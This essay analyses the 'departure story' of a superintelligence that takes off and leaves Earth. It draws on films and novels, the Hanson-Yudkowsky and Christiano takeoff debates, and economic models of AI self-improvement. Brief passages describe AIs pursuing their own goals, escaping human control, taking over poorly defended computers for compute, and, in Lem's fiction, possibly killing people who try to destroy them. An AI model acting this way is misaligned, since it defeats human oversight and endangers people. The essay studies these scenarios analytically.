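# Would a superintelligence take off suddenly and leave Earth? How reliable the story is as a model of AI's future

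## What does the story of a departing superintelligence claim?

A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. None exists yet. In one familiar story about the first one, called the departure story here, an AI improves itself until it is far more capable than people, then leaves them behind, largely unharmed. The story appears mostly in films and novels, but the roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber have predicted something close to it. Both expect advanced machines to head out into space.

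The best-known version is the ending of Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), in which a lonely man named Theodore falls in love with Samantha, his AI operating system. Late in the film, she tells him that she is changing faster now and finds it unsettling. Other operating systems have built a "hyper-intelligent" version of the dead philosopher Alan Watts, and she asks Theodore if he minds her talking with Watts "post-verbally", which he hears as tones and static.

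Then one day his devices can't find her. When she comes back, she explains that she had shut down for an upgrade that she and a group of other operating systems wrote, which lets them "move past matter as our processing platform". Theodore asks how many others she is talking to at that moment, and she says 8,316. She is in love with 641 of them, and this has all happened over the last few weeks.

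Soon afterwards every operating system leaves. When Theodore asks Samantha where she is going, she says it would be hard to explain, but the place is "not of the physical world". The film ends with Theodore and his neighbour Amy on a roof as the sun rises over a quiet city. Ordinary software still works, and in the same sequence Theodore uses a plain text program to dictate a letter to his ex-wife.

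Reviewers focused on different parts of the story. The artist Cécile B. Evans, writing in Spike Art Magazine, was surprised that Samantha leaves Theodore, since film computers usually try to destroy the man. She thought such endings might be a good alternative to both human extinction and the happy romance. Claire L. Evans, in Grantland's *A ‘Flowers for Algernon’ for the Digital Age* (2014), read the plot as a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump from human-level AI to superintelligence. She told readers that AI thinkers generally agreed such a jump would come, but they did not agree then and have not since. Her remark is good evidence that the idea had reached film reviews by 2014, but it isn't evidence about AI itself.

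### Other ways of leaving

Novelists had been sending superintelligences away long before *Her*, and they disagree about what going away consists of.

In *Imaginary Magnitude*, Stanisław Lem tells the story of Golem XIV, a machine that never moves, through invented lectures and an invented afterword. The US military built Golem to help it fight wars, but the computer lost interest in them and lectures to scientists at MIT instead. At 2:10 one morning, the electricity meters show Golem drawing 90% of its permitted power for nine minutes, while Honest Annie, a second and more advanced machine, also draws more than usual. Then consumption stops. From the next day, Golem says nothing to anyone. A month later, engineers get permission to open it and find damage that most experts think was deliberate, meant to prevent repairs. The narrator never learns whether Golem set out on some invisible cosmic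 journey or came to a bad end while trying to reach a higher level of intelligence. The *Golem XIV* page on Lem.pl, the author's official site, calls the event an "inexplicable departure from the human world", and the book explains little more. The public soon forgets the affair.

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), the superintelligence leaves, if at all, only by turning its attention elsewhere. Two AIs, each half of a planned whole, merge despite laws meant to prevent it. The merged mind spans the worldwide computer network and soon reports that it has found a transmission from the Alpha Centauri star system. The humans who helped it collect their pay and go back to their lives.

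Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a rich and peaceful society of humans and AIs, take place in a galaxy where whole civilisations "sublime". His 1994 essay *A few notes on The Culture* mentions an uncountable number of species that have retreated from galactic life or vanished from the normal universe. According to *Space Opera Beyond Space*, by the literary scholar Sara Martín Alegre (2013), the novels place the Sublime in dimensions seven to eleven, and those who go there give up matter to exist as pure energy. In *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), a people called the Gzilt vote to go. On the appointed day they chant "I Sublime" with the people closest to them and vanish. Most of those who sublime in these books are biological, but in *Look to Windward* (2000) a perfect AI always sublimes, so the Culture builds its AIs with imperfections.

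None of these characters leaves by spaceship. Flight into space, the version that Moravec and Schmidhuber have in mind, would require factories, fuel and launches, and people would presumably see it happening. To withdraw as Golem does, a machine only has to stop answering, and nobody outside could tell this from a breakdown. Leaving the physical world would require physics that nobody has. A prediction that a superintelligence will "leave" could mean any of these, and an argument for one may not support another.

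### Five claims in one story

A film can make the departure story feel like a single event. It is really five claims, each of which can be true or false:

1. The takeoff, which is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, is fast.
2. The AI acts on its own goals.
3. It wants to leave.
4. It is able to leave.
5. Earth and humanity come through intact.

("Wants" is meant thinly here. An AI wants to leave, in this sense, if it reliably steers towards leaving when it has the choice. It needn't feel anything.)

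We can see that these claims are separate by imagining, for each one, a future in which it is false but as much of the rest of the story as possible is true.

Suppose the takeoff is slow, and AI systems improve over forty years, gradually come to pursue their own ends, and eventually leave with plenty of warning. This would still be a departure, but people would have had decades to bargain with the machines, copy what they need or change the machines' design. The Gzilt story is like this. Martín Alegre notes that civilisations ready to sublime are always old and stable, and the Gzilt watch a countdown.

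The takeoff could also be fast without the AI ever acquiring goals of its own. A government might tell its new superintelligence to move its operations to the asteroid belt, and it would go because it carries out instructions. The machines would then leave Earth without harming anyone, but humans would have made the decision and could reverse it. PopMatters' *In Love with ‘Her’ Hallucination in Our Era of Rising AI* (2025) raises the possibility that the operating systems in the film never left, and that the company that made them switched them off after deciding its experiment had got out of hand. Theodore would have seen the same error message in either case.

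The AI might also have its own goals and prefer to stay. This is normal in the Culture, whose AIs run its ships and habitats and live among its humans. Banks allowed that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with the people who made them, but he thought the design of their software could make cooperation more likely. The Culture's AIs design their successors to enjoy existence and to want to understand things, and he argued that such a mind would find the galaxy inexhaustibly interesting. The Culture has had the option of subliming for about 8,000 years. Small groups of people and AIs take it all the time, but the great majority keeps putting it off, partly from curiosity and partly because it thinks those who left have neglected their duties by letting tyrants and genocides go unchecked.

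An AI that doesn't care about people need not leave Earth. In Brian Aldiss's story "Neanderthal Planet" (1969), the machines find humans dull, so they keep the remaining 19,940 on a reserve and carry on running the Earth. Boredom with humanity gives an AI a reason to ignore people, but it would need a further reason to leave, and *Her* conflates the two.

An AI might want to leave and be unable to. PopMatters asks where Samantha and the others could possibly go, since they run on circuits in data centres. Every computer anyone has built is a physical object that draws power, and a program can move only to another such object. The script of *Her* addresses this in one line, about moving past matter. An AI that couldn't do that would have to get hardware into space before it could follow, or it might try some other exit and fail. Lem's narrator takes the second outcome seriously, since for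 all he knows, Golem and Honest Annie destroyed themselves reaching for something beyond them.

Last, the AI could take off quickly, choose to go, succeed, and still leave Earth in ruins. It might use up mines, power stations and farmland to build whatever carries it away. Or it might do no violence but take with it the systems that by then run hospitals and banks. In *Her*, the loss of every AI assistant on one evening causes heartbreak but apparently no other trouble. That fits the economist Robin Hanson's complaint that AIs so capable would already have transformed the film's economy. Harm can also come before the exit. In Lem's book, plotters try to blow up Golem and Honest Annie. Their truck's brakes jam, a radio fails, two of them come down with meningitis, others get caught in a fire, and four die when their dynamite explodes. A physicist among them concludes that these were not ordinary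 accidents, so even the quietest departure in this group may have involved killing people.

The claims are not perfectly independent. An AI with no goals of its own can "want" to leave only in the borrowed sense that someone has told it to, and a fast takeoff might leave people less time to protect themselves. But none of the five implies the next, which matters for how much belief the whole story deserves. It is true only if all five parts are. Say that someone finds each claim quite plausible and gives it an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold. The chance of the full story is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%. (The 80% is only an illustration. Several of the claims may deserve much less, or more.)

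### What "fast" means

The first of the five claims has attracted by far the most research, and it comes with its own vocabulary.

A fast takeoff here means one that lasts months or less. Other writers use different cutoffs, so they may disagree about whether the same takeoff is fast or slow. The one in *Her* seems to qualify as fast, since Samantha places the big changes within a few weeks. The film also shows how hard it is to tell when a takeoff begins. On her first day, according to PopMatters, Samantha picks her name from a book of 180,000 baby names that she has read in two hundredths of a second. She reads far better than any human but still has a lot to learn about people. "Roughly human-level" has to cover systems with abilities this uneven, and two observers could reasonably disagree by years about when such a system reached that level.

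Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. The story's operating systems do this when they write their own upgrade. Progress accelerates only if successive rounds of improvement bring larger gains or come more quickly. If every round adds 10 points to some measure of ability and takes equally long, ability rises at a steady pace. If the first round adds 10 points, the second 5, the third 2.5 and so on, the process can continue forever without adding more than 20 points in total.

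An intelligence explosion happens if recursive self-improvement accelerates so much that AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965. Recursive self-improvement may or may not lead to an explosion, but people often argue that AI will improve itself and assume they have also shown that an explosion will follow.

Two other mix-ups are common. One is between how fast a takeoff goes and when it starts. Forecasts of the starting date are called timelines. Suppose one forecaster expects human-level AI in 2028 and superintelligence in 2048, while another expects human-level AI in 2060 and superintelligence three months later. The first has the shorter timeline but the slower takeoff. Evidence that human-level AI is close would support the first forecaster's starting date, but would not by itself show that either forecaster is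 right about speed.

The other mix-up is between the speed of AI progress and the speed of change in the physical world. A company can copy an improved AI model to computers on several continents within a day, but a new chip factory takes years to build. It's quite possible for AI research to advance quickly while the physical world changes little, and a superintelligence could in principle exist for some time before it had built anything large. Departure stories tend to hide this gap because a machine that falls silent or slips into another dimension doesn't have to build anything first. A machine that leaves by rocket needs a launch pad, so it can't leave faster than physical construction allows.

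As of December 2026, the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, so recursive self-improvement in the modest sense has already begun. People still direct that research and review the results.

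## Why did some thinkers expect a sudden takeoff, and why did others disagree?

People had little to measure during the first half century of argument about whether self-improving AI would take off suddenly. They reasoned from analogies with evolution, nuclear reactors and economic history, and much of their disagreement came from trusting different analogies.

### Better designers and harder designs

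I. J. Good made the original argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design even better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

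The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good only implied that the process repeats, with each AI better at AI research than the last.

Good's passage is not a proof, although an article on the website Gizmodo called it a "simple and elegant proof". The first step is reasonable, since a machine that designs machines better than any human can probably improve on its own human-made design. But Good's definition doesn't settle how large the improvement will be or how long it will take. A better designer may also face a harder design problem, because earlier designers have already made the easy improvements.

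Even if every machine builds a better one, as Good said, progress can speed up or slow down, depending on how quickly the design work gets harder. Suppose that each machine is 10% better at design than the one that built it, and that the first redesign takes a year. If each redesign is 5% harder than the one before, the work goes slightly faster each time, and the tenth redesign takes about eight months. If each is 20% harder, the tenth takes more than two years. In both cases, the tenth successor is about 2.6 times as good a designer as the original.

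(I.e. Good's premises can all be true while his conclusion is false. The percentages are invented, and nothing in his argument favours one set over the other.)

So Good must also assume that designers improve faster than design gets harder. That may well be true. Ord calls the increasing difficulty the "fishing-out effect", a term from economics, and allows that the gains from self-improvement could quickly fizzle out. Economists' growth equations also depend on how these two rates compare.

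### Beyond the point of prediction

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge accepted Good's idea of a runaway. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he argued that people could know very little about the world after it. He called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded".

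Vinge compared this change to the evolution of humans. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection lets them. Humans can imagine what would happen if they did something, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought a machine that could run such simulations at far higher speeds would be as big a break with the human past as humans were with the animals before them. It would also create still more intelligent machines, each in less time. He expected the trigger to surprise people, perhaps even the researchers responsible, and he wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" later. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

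His key assumption is that the new minds will differ from human ones in more than speed. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that simply runs faster. To suggest that something stronger might be possible, he asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. People could partly predict what a sped-up human would do, since they know a fair amount about what humans do with extra time, but they might not be able to predict a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a dog's.

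This is an argument about prediction, though, and it does little to show that the takeoff will be fast. No chimpanzee could have foreseen cities, even though humans took a very long time to build them. It is also awkward for the departure story. Anyone who believes that every model fails past this point has no grounds for confidence that the machines will leave, or that they'll stay. (Vinge didn't stick to the rule himself. He thought human extinction was one possibility, and he reasoned about others from the ways people treat animals.)

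Vinge also described how he might be wrong. In that scenario, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. People would have very powerful machines that never "woke up", and would probably remember the period as a golden age. This is the same problem of design getting harder, but here it prevents a takeoff from starting.

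### One project pulls away

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect the explosion to happen inside a single project, which Good and Vinge had given little reason to expect. He made his case in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008. The posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

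Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to compound interest. A bond that pays a fixed sum each year makes its owner richer at a steady rate, but if the owner uses the payments to buy more bonds, the wealth grows exponentially. Humans have improved their technology at a roughly exponential rate with brains that stayed the same, and Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the brains improved as well. He thought an AI that rewrote its own thinking would either soon stall, because its improvements failed to produce further ones, or improve in a rapid cascade, which he called going "foom". A gentle takeoff would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, and he saw no reason to expect that.

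I think this step is too quick, or at least it needs numbers that he didn't have.

A process can accelerate without being sudden. In the first example above, each redesign is 5% harder and nothing is exactly balanced, yet about twenty years pass before a redesign takes less than a month.

Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect a jump, and he stressed that they didn't all have to be true:

- Humans and chimpanzees share most of their DNA and much of their brain anatomy, but only humans build rockets. There may be a threshold at which a few last changes to a mind make it far more capable. (He said that the evidence only "lightly" suggested this.)
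- A slowly improving AI could suddenly get far more computing power, by renting it or by taking over badly defended computers. He compared this to a pile of uranium, in which the same reactions fizzle or run away depending on how much uranium there is.
- Neurons fire a hundred or so times a second, while computer chips run through billions of cycles. Once somebody works out how to make chips think well, high-grade thought might speed up all at once.
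- At some point an AI would understand AI theory well enough to redesign itself from top to bottom.

Yudkowsky expected one project to keep the gains because the AI programs of 2008 differed so much in design that one could hardly use what another had learned. An AI could change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with different code. He therefore assumed that improvements would stay where they were made. His argument for a local explosion, in which the first system to start compounding its improvements leaves the others behind, depends on that assumption.

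Yudkowsky thought a takeoff in days or weeks was possible, and people often summarise his view that way, but he also wrote that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

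The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the discussion a common vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into making the system smarter, weighted by how good they are at it. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Progress goes twice as fast if optimisation power doubles and recalcitrance stays the same, but its speed doesn't change if both double. Once an AI does most of the work on itself, each gain in its intelligence also raises the optimisation power, so progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast. Good left out the assumption that recalcitrance would rise more slowly. Yudkowsky had similarly recast Good's claim in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) as a question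 about the returns on reinvesting intelligence.

Bostrom also sorted takeoffs by how long they last. AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, lists his categories: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. His definition of "fast" is much stricter than the one used here, which includes a three-month takeoff. Yudkowsky's two-year foom would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

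The fraction helps describe the disagreement but can't settle it, because nobody knew how either quantity would behave near human level. *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, a commentary on the chapter, argued that Bostrom's case for the faster takeoffs was weak. An AI might get a boost from spare hardware or from the huge stock of human writing, but each boost can happen only once, and developers had probably used up both already. A faster takeoff would then depend on a very large rise in optimisation power.

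### Thousands of small insights

Hanson began his side of the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to improve a set of tools, use the improved tools to make still better ones, and keep the results to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Then he gave what he considered the closest real example. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart understood computers, the most powerful invention of his century, well before most people did, and he led a skilled team that worked on this kind of loop for years. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding,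 and the team broke up. His ideas were important, but his tools never made his own team radically more productive, even at making tools.

Hanson argued that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that these usually build up across a large community of people who make and use it. Since no single team has them all, he thought, none can get far ahead of the community it depends on. He also thought that information had come to leak much more easily over time. Early life seems to have wiped out every rival form, but the first farmers and the first industrialists gained a smaller advantage over their competitors, partly because others could copy them.

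He also objected to the compound-interest argument. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed each other up, yet overall growth is usually still steady and exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model that includes only two factors that help each other, and leaves out everything else, including diminishing returns, can show growth to infinity. For a sudden takeoff to happen in reality, he argued, the loop between those two factors would have to be much stronger than everything that dampens it.

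This doesn't mean that Hanson expected the future to be slow. As Yudkowsky understood him, a large and varied population of specialised AIs would trade knowledge and skills, and the economy around them would grow together, with a much shorter doubling time than today's. (Yudkowsky warned that he might be misrepresenting this, and the two debaters did misread each other at times. Hanson thought that Yudkowsky's scenario needed an AI to become more than a hundred billion billion times as capable in about a week. Yudkowsky said that didn't sound right, and that he had in mind some years of work to reach the critical point and a smaller jump after it.)

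Yudkowsky mainly objected that all of Hanson's evidence comes from a world in which nobody can redesign the human brain. He said that using it to predict self-improving AI was like working out how a bird would fly above the atmosphere. Hanson replied that new theories about unfamiliar things are very easy to invent, and that he would rather rely on theories that had already worked on familiar things. I don't see how either could have won this argument in 2008.

 

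Hanson has kept to his view. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that innovation is mostly small advances with a few bigger ones, and that even academic citations show no sign of progress coming in large lumps. In 2023 he told the podcaster Richard Hanania, in *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, that business firms are already superintelligences of a kind and that they improve only slowly. The comparison is a fair reason not to assume that anything smarter than a person will take off. But a firm can't copy its best engineer ten thousand times, as an AI company can nearly do with its best model.

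Later developments have supported Yudkowsky on one point. He doubted that anyone could build an AI that did biology research as well as a human but could do nothing else, and compared such an AI to an economy that makes toasters but can't make light bulbs. The leading AI models of 2026 are generalists, which is closer to what he expected than to a market of narrow specialists.

### Weaker AIs come first

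The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a different case for gradual change in 2018. Like Yudkowsky, he expected superintelligence to transform the world, but he disagreed about the years before it. It is usually easier to build a worse version of something than a better one, so before anybody builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will have built a very powerful one. He thought this weaker AI would have almost as large an effect, so superintelligence would arrive in a world that AI had already transformed. Self-improvement made little difference to the argument, because the weaker AI would also be improving itself, only more slowly.

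Under the test he proposed, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. For example, if output doubles between the start of 2031 and the end of 2034, and then doubles again during 2035, the takeoff is slow. If output instead grows at its usual rate until the end of 2034 and then doubles during 2035, the takeoff is fast.

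Even this "slow" takeoff would be extremely fast by ordinary standards. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Doubling it in four years would take growth of about 19% a year, and Christiano expected growth to rise from around 50% to 100% in only a few years. He chose the threshold so that a fast takeoff would be unlike any plausible precedent in economic history.

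A worked example in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how fast a takeoff can be and still count as slow. Suppose AIs can do any work that people do, and their output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AIs start the year producing as much as humans, since the total then goes from two units to four. Four years earlier, AIs produced almost nothing, so the total had already roughly doubled over those four years, and a little normal growth in human output completes the doubling. This takeoff therefore counts as slow. If AI output instead grew tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AIs produced only an eighth as much as humans. AIs would have added only about 12% to the total over the previous four years, so this takeoff would count as fast.

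The term "slow takeoff" has caused a lot of confusion because it suggests that powerful AI is far away, whereas Christiano argued that AI would have large effects sooner. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

Christiano's test also measures economic growth rather than AI progress. If a five-year AI-driven boom were followed by a three-month jump from human-level AI to superintelligence, the test would count the takeoff as slow, even though the jump took only months. The test could also count a takeoff as fast when the AI itself improved gradually. This could happen if AI improved steadily for ten years while regulation kept it out of most industries, until one system got around every barrier at once.

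Yudkowsky expected something like the second case. In a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went through the 2018 essay point by point, and Yudkowsky denied that an AI with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. He said that chimpanzees have most of the machinery of the human brain but don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon, and that the first nuclear reactor had no practical effect when it was almost critical, an hour before it went critical. He also argued that an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval takes up most of the time. He forecast that the economy would grow at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

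Christiano had already answered the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science or run an economy, so a huge gain in usefulness could arise as a side effect. AI companies try to make their systems useful at every stage, so an AI at the chimpanzee stage would be much more useful than a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had still shown that a small change in design can open up many skills at once, and that AI developers might find a similar change before weaker systems had spread through the economy. Christiano granted that technology sometimes jumps, and gave nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his pattern.

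Weaker AIs have proved very useful, at least in software, as Christiano predicted. But world output has not yet doubled within a four-year period, so his test is still unresolved, and success in one industry doesn't settle Yudkowsky's point about slower industries.

The same exchange is relevant to whether gains stay local. Yudkowsky noted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, broke the trend in Go performance while adding very little to techniques AI researchers already had. If a small addition can do that, sudden jumps look more likely. But when everybody works with the same basic techniques, rivals can also copy the addition more easily than Yudkowsky assumed in 2008.

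### Where the camps part

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought growth could speed up enormously. They disagreed mainly about whether an explosion would be local or economy-wide, which depended mostly on how easily one project's improvements would spread to others. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether change would be sudden or continuous, which depended mostly on whether a slightly weaker AI is slightly less useful or nearly useless.

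A takeoff can be sudden or local without being both. One company might pull steadily ahead of the rest over five years, which would be local but continuous. Or somebody might publish a discovery that improves every company's AI in the same month, which would be sudden but not local.

The departure story also depends heavily on whether there is one dominant AI or many. If a single system has outgrown everything else, its decision alone could determine whether AI leaves. With many AIs at a similar level, some might leave while others stayed, and people would probably replace the ones that left. In *Her*, every operating system leaves at once, which requires either very good coordination or something close to a single mind.

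The people who argued for a sudden takeoff generally did not expect it to end in a peaceful exit. Yudkowsky thought the default outcome was fatal. But in 2008 he described an ending close to the departure story. Picturing what a benevolent superintelligence should do, he imagined it setting up a world with better rules, fading into the background, and finally "folding up and vanishing when it is no longer needed". He offered this as a personal hope, not a forecast, and thought programmers should not build it in.

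## What do the equations of self-improvement predict?

Good's argument depends on whether AI designers improve faster than their designs get harder to improve. In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published an equation with a number for each of these effects. It can explain why economies grew at a fairly steady rate through the twentieth century while the number of researchers kept climbing. Ord points out that several recent models of self-improving AI start from this equation.

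### Replacing the researchers

Jones's equation gives the speed at which a technology improves:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of the technology. In models of AI it usually means efficiency, or how much work an AI can do with a given amount of computing.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and are hard to coordinate.
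- β (beta) is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, then each time the technology doubles, the same researchers produce only half the percentage growth they did before.

Ideas get harder to find partly because nobody can discover the same one twice. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists some easy improvements that AI developers have already made, such as removing duplicated text from their training data.

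If the number of researchers stays fixed and β is above zero, technology's percentage growth keeps falling. Jones suggested that technology had still grown exponentially because a growing population supplied more researchers.

AI could supply them much faster. Suppose AI can do all the research itself, and a company has a fixed stock of chips. If its engineers halve the computing that each AI researcher needs, the company can run twice as many of them. Research labour is then computing power multiplied by efficiency, or L = C × A. Putting that into Jones's equation gives:

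dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Better software now slows research by leaving fewer easy ideas, but also speeds it up by adding researchers. The exponent on A, 1+λ−β, shows which effect is stronger. If it is exactly 1, efficiency grows by the same percentage every year. That percentage rises over time if the exponent is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The exponent is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, or equivalently, whenever λ/β, the returns to research, is above 1.

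The model keeps C fixed to isolate an intelligence explosion driven by software, without new chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) focuses on this loop because a company can use improved software for research almost immediately, without waiting for new factories.

The letter r has different meanings in different papers. Ord uses it for the exponent, while others use it for the ratio λ/β. Both have their threshold at 1, so the difference is easy to miss. But the same ratio can produce very different takeoffs. A ratio of 2 gives an exponent of 1.1 if λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, but 1.5 if λ = 1 and β = 0.5.

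### A thousandfold gain

Suppose AI efficiency, A, first doubles in six months. Each time A doubles, it improves 2^exponent times as fast, but the next doubling requires twice as large an increase. So each doubling takes 2 ÷ 2^exponent, or 2^(1−exponent), times as long as the one before.

With an exponent of 1.1, that factor is 2^(−0.1), or about 0.933. The first doubling takes 6 months, the second 5.6, the third 5.2, and so on. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by 1,024, and the time they take is the sum of a geometric series:

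6 × (1 − 0.933^10) ÷ (1 − 0.933) ≈ 45 months

The same arithmetic for other exponents gives:

| Exponent | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together | Next ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.149 times | 21 months | 121 months | 484 months |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 60 months | 60 months |
| 1.1 | 0.933 times | 3.2 months | 45 months | 22 months |
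| 1.3 | 0.812 times | 0.9 months | 28 months | 3.5 months |

Small changes in the exponent make a large difference, but only later. The first three doublings take about 21 months with an exponent of 0.8 and 17 months with 1.1. Measurements of AI efficiency are noisy, so an observer at that point might not be able to tell which curve progress was following. The second thousandfold gain then takes 40 years with an exponent of 0.8 and less than two years with 1.1.

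With an exponent of 1.3, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into the first 32 months. This is singular growth, which reaches infinity in finite time. Ord isn't sure anyone working on these models believes this would really happen. Modellers typically expect something to interrupt the growth first, and use the curve to describe the period before the interruption.

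The starting speed matters as well as the exponent. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, every time in the table would be a sixth as long, and even the 0.8 case would reach a thousandfold gain in 20 months. If the first doubling took a week, the 0.8 case would need about 20 weeks. So an exponent above 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fast takeoff. When the first doubling takes six months, the 1.3 case needs more than two years for its first thousandfold gain.

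### Estimates of the returns

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used historical data to test whether the returns to research are above 1. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

In their example, one AI writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that needs 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and later ones are faster still. If that pattern continued, progress would become infinite after eight months. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether each doubling needs more than twice as many papers as the last.

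The same question applies to human research, so past data can help answer it. The returns to research are roughly the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, the median improvement on large problems was 28% a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the US grew about 7% a year. That gives a ratio of 4, although the authors trust this figure much less than the others.

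They put more weight on work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. For image recognition, Epoch's central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were:

- computer chess: 0.8
- linear programming, a standard method of optimisation: 1.1
- the amount of data that game-playing AIs need to learn: 1.6
- programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems: 3.5

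Forethought then raised the estimate. Better training combines with other improvements, such as ways to make a finished model think faster, and this might double the ratio. AI systems also gain abilities that efficiency figures don't capture, which might double it again. After both changes, Forethought's best guess was between about 1 and 4.

But researchers made this progress while their computing power was growing quickly, and they may have needed that growth to test their ideas. To allow for fixed hardware, Forethought cut its guess to about 0.5 to 2. How much a shortage of computing power would slow AI research is much disputed.

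The two ends of that range imply very different speeds. Forethought's calculations leave out duplicated effort, which amounts to setting λ at 1. Each doubling then takes twice as long as the last if the ratio is 0.5, and about 0.71 times as long if it is 2. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take 85 years at a ratio of 0.5 and a little over three months at a ratio of 2.

The inputs are also less reliable than their decimal places make them look. Epoch measured research effort by the number of researchers, which ignores any change in how good they were. Its image recognition figure is for the computing power needed to train an AI, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to use one. The two upward adjustments and the cut for hardware are judgements, and each is about as large as the gap between a fizzle and an explosion. Forethought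 concluded that a software-driven explosion was "at least decently likely" if hardware stayed fixed and people didn't prevent it. The data are consistent with that conclusion, but also with many others.

A fizzle could still be fast for a while. If the ratio is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. These five doublings give about a thirtyfold gain in ten months, before progress slows further. In Forethought's view, this might be similar to the yearly improvement in the best AI systems at the time, including the gains from more chips and more money.

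The starting figure of one month is itself a guess. Forethought estimated that AI efficiency was doubling about every six months in early 2025, and supposed that full automation might cut this to a month or two. It reasoned that training a leading AI takes far more computing than running one copy, so within a few years the chips that had trained one could probably run many millions of copies, and a large share of them could do AI research. However, the first AIs able to do the whole job might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, and the explosion, if there was one, would start much more slowly.

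### How large, and with what help?

Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate how far an explosion would go, which a ratio above 1 doesn't determine, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their answer depends on the speed-up when AI first takes over the research, how steeply the returns diminish, and how much software can improve before it reaches its limits. They gave a probability of about 60% that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. A year of AI progress here means a year of total progress at recent rates, from hardware as well as software.

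So the outcome they thought most likely would be extraordinary for any other technology, but far smaller than a leap to infinity. Whether three years of progress is enough to get from human-level AI to superintelligence is a separate question.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors at once, not just software. Advances in one sector can speed up research in another, and a richer economy can fund more research in all of them. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are stronger than diminishing returns, so loops that are too weak to cause explosive growth alone may be enough in combination.

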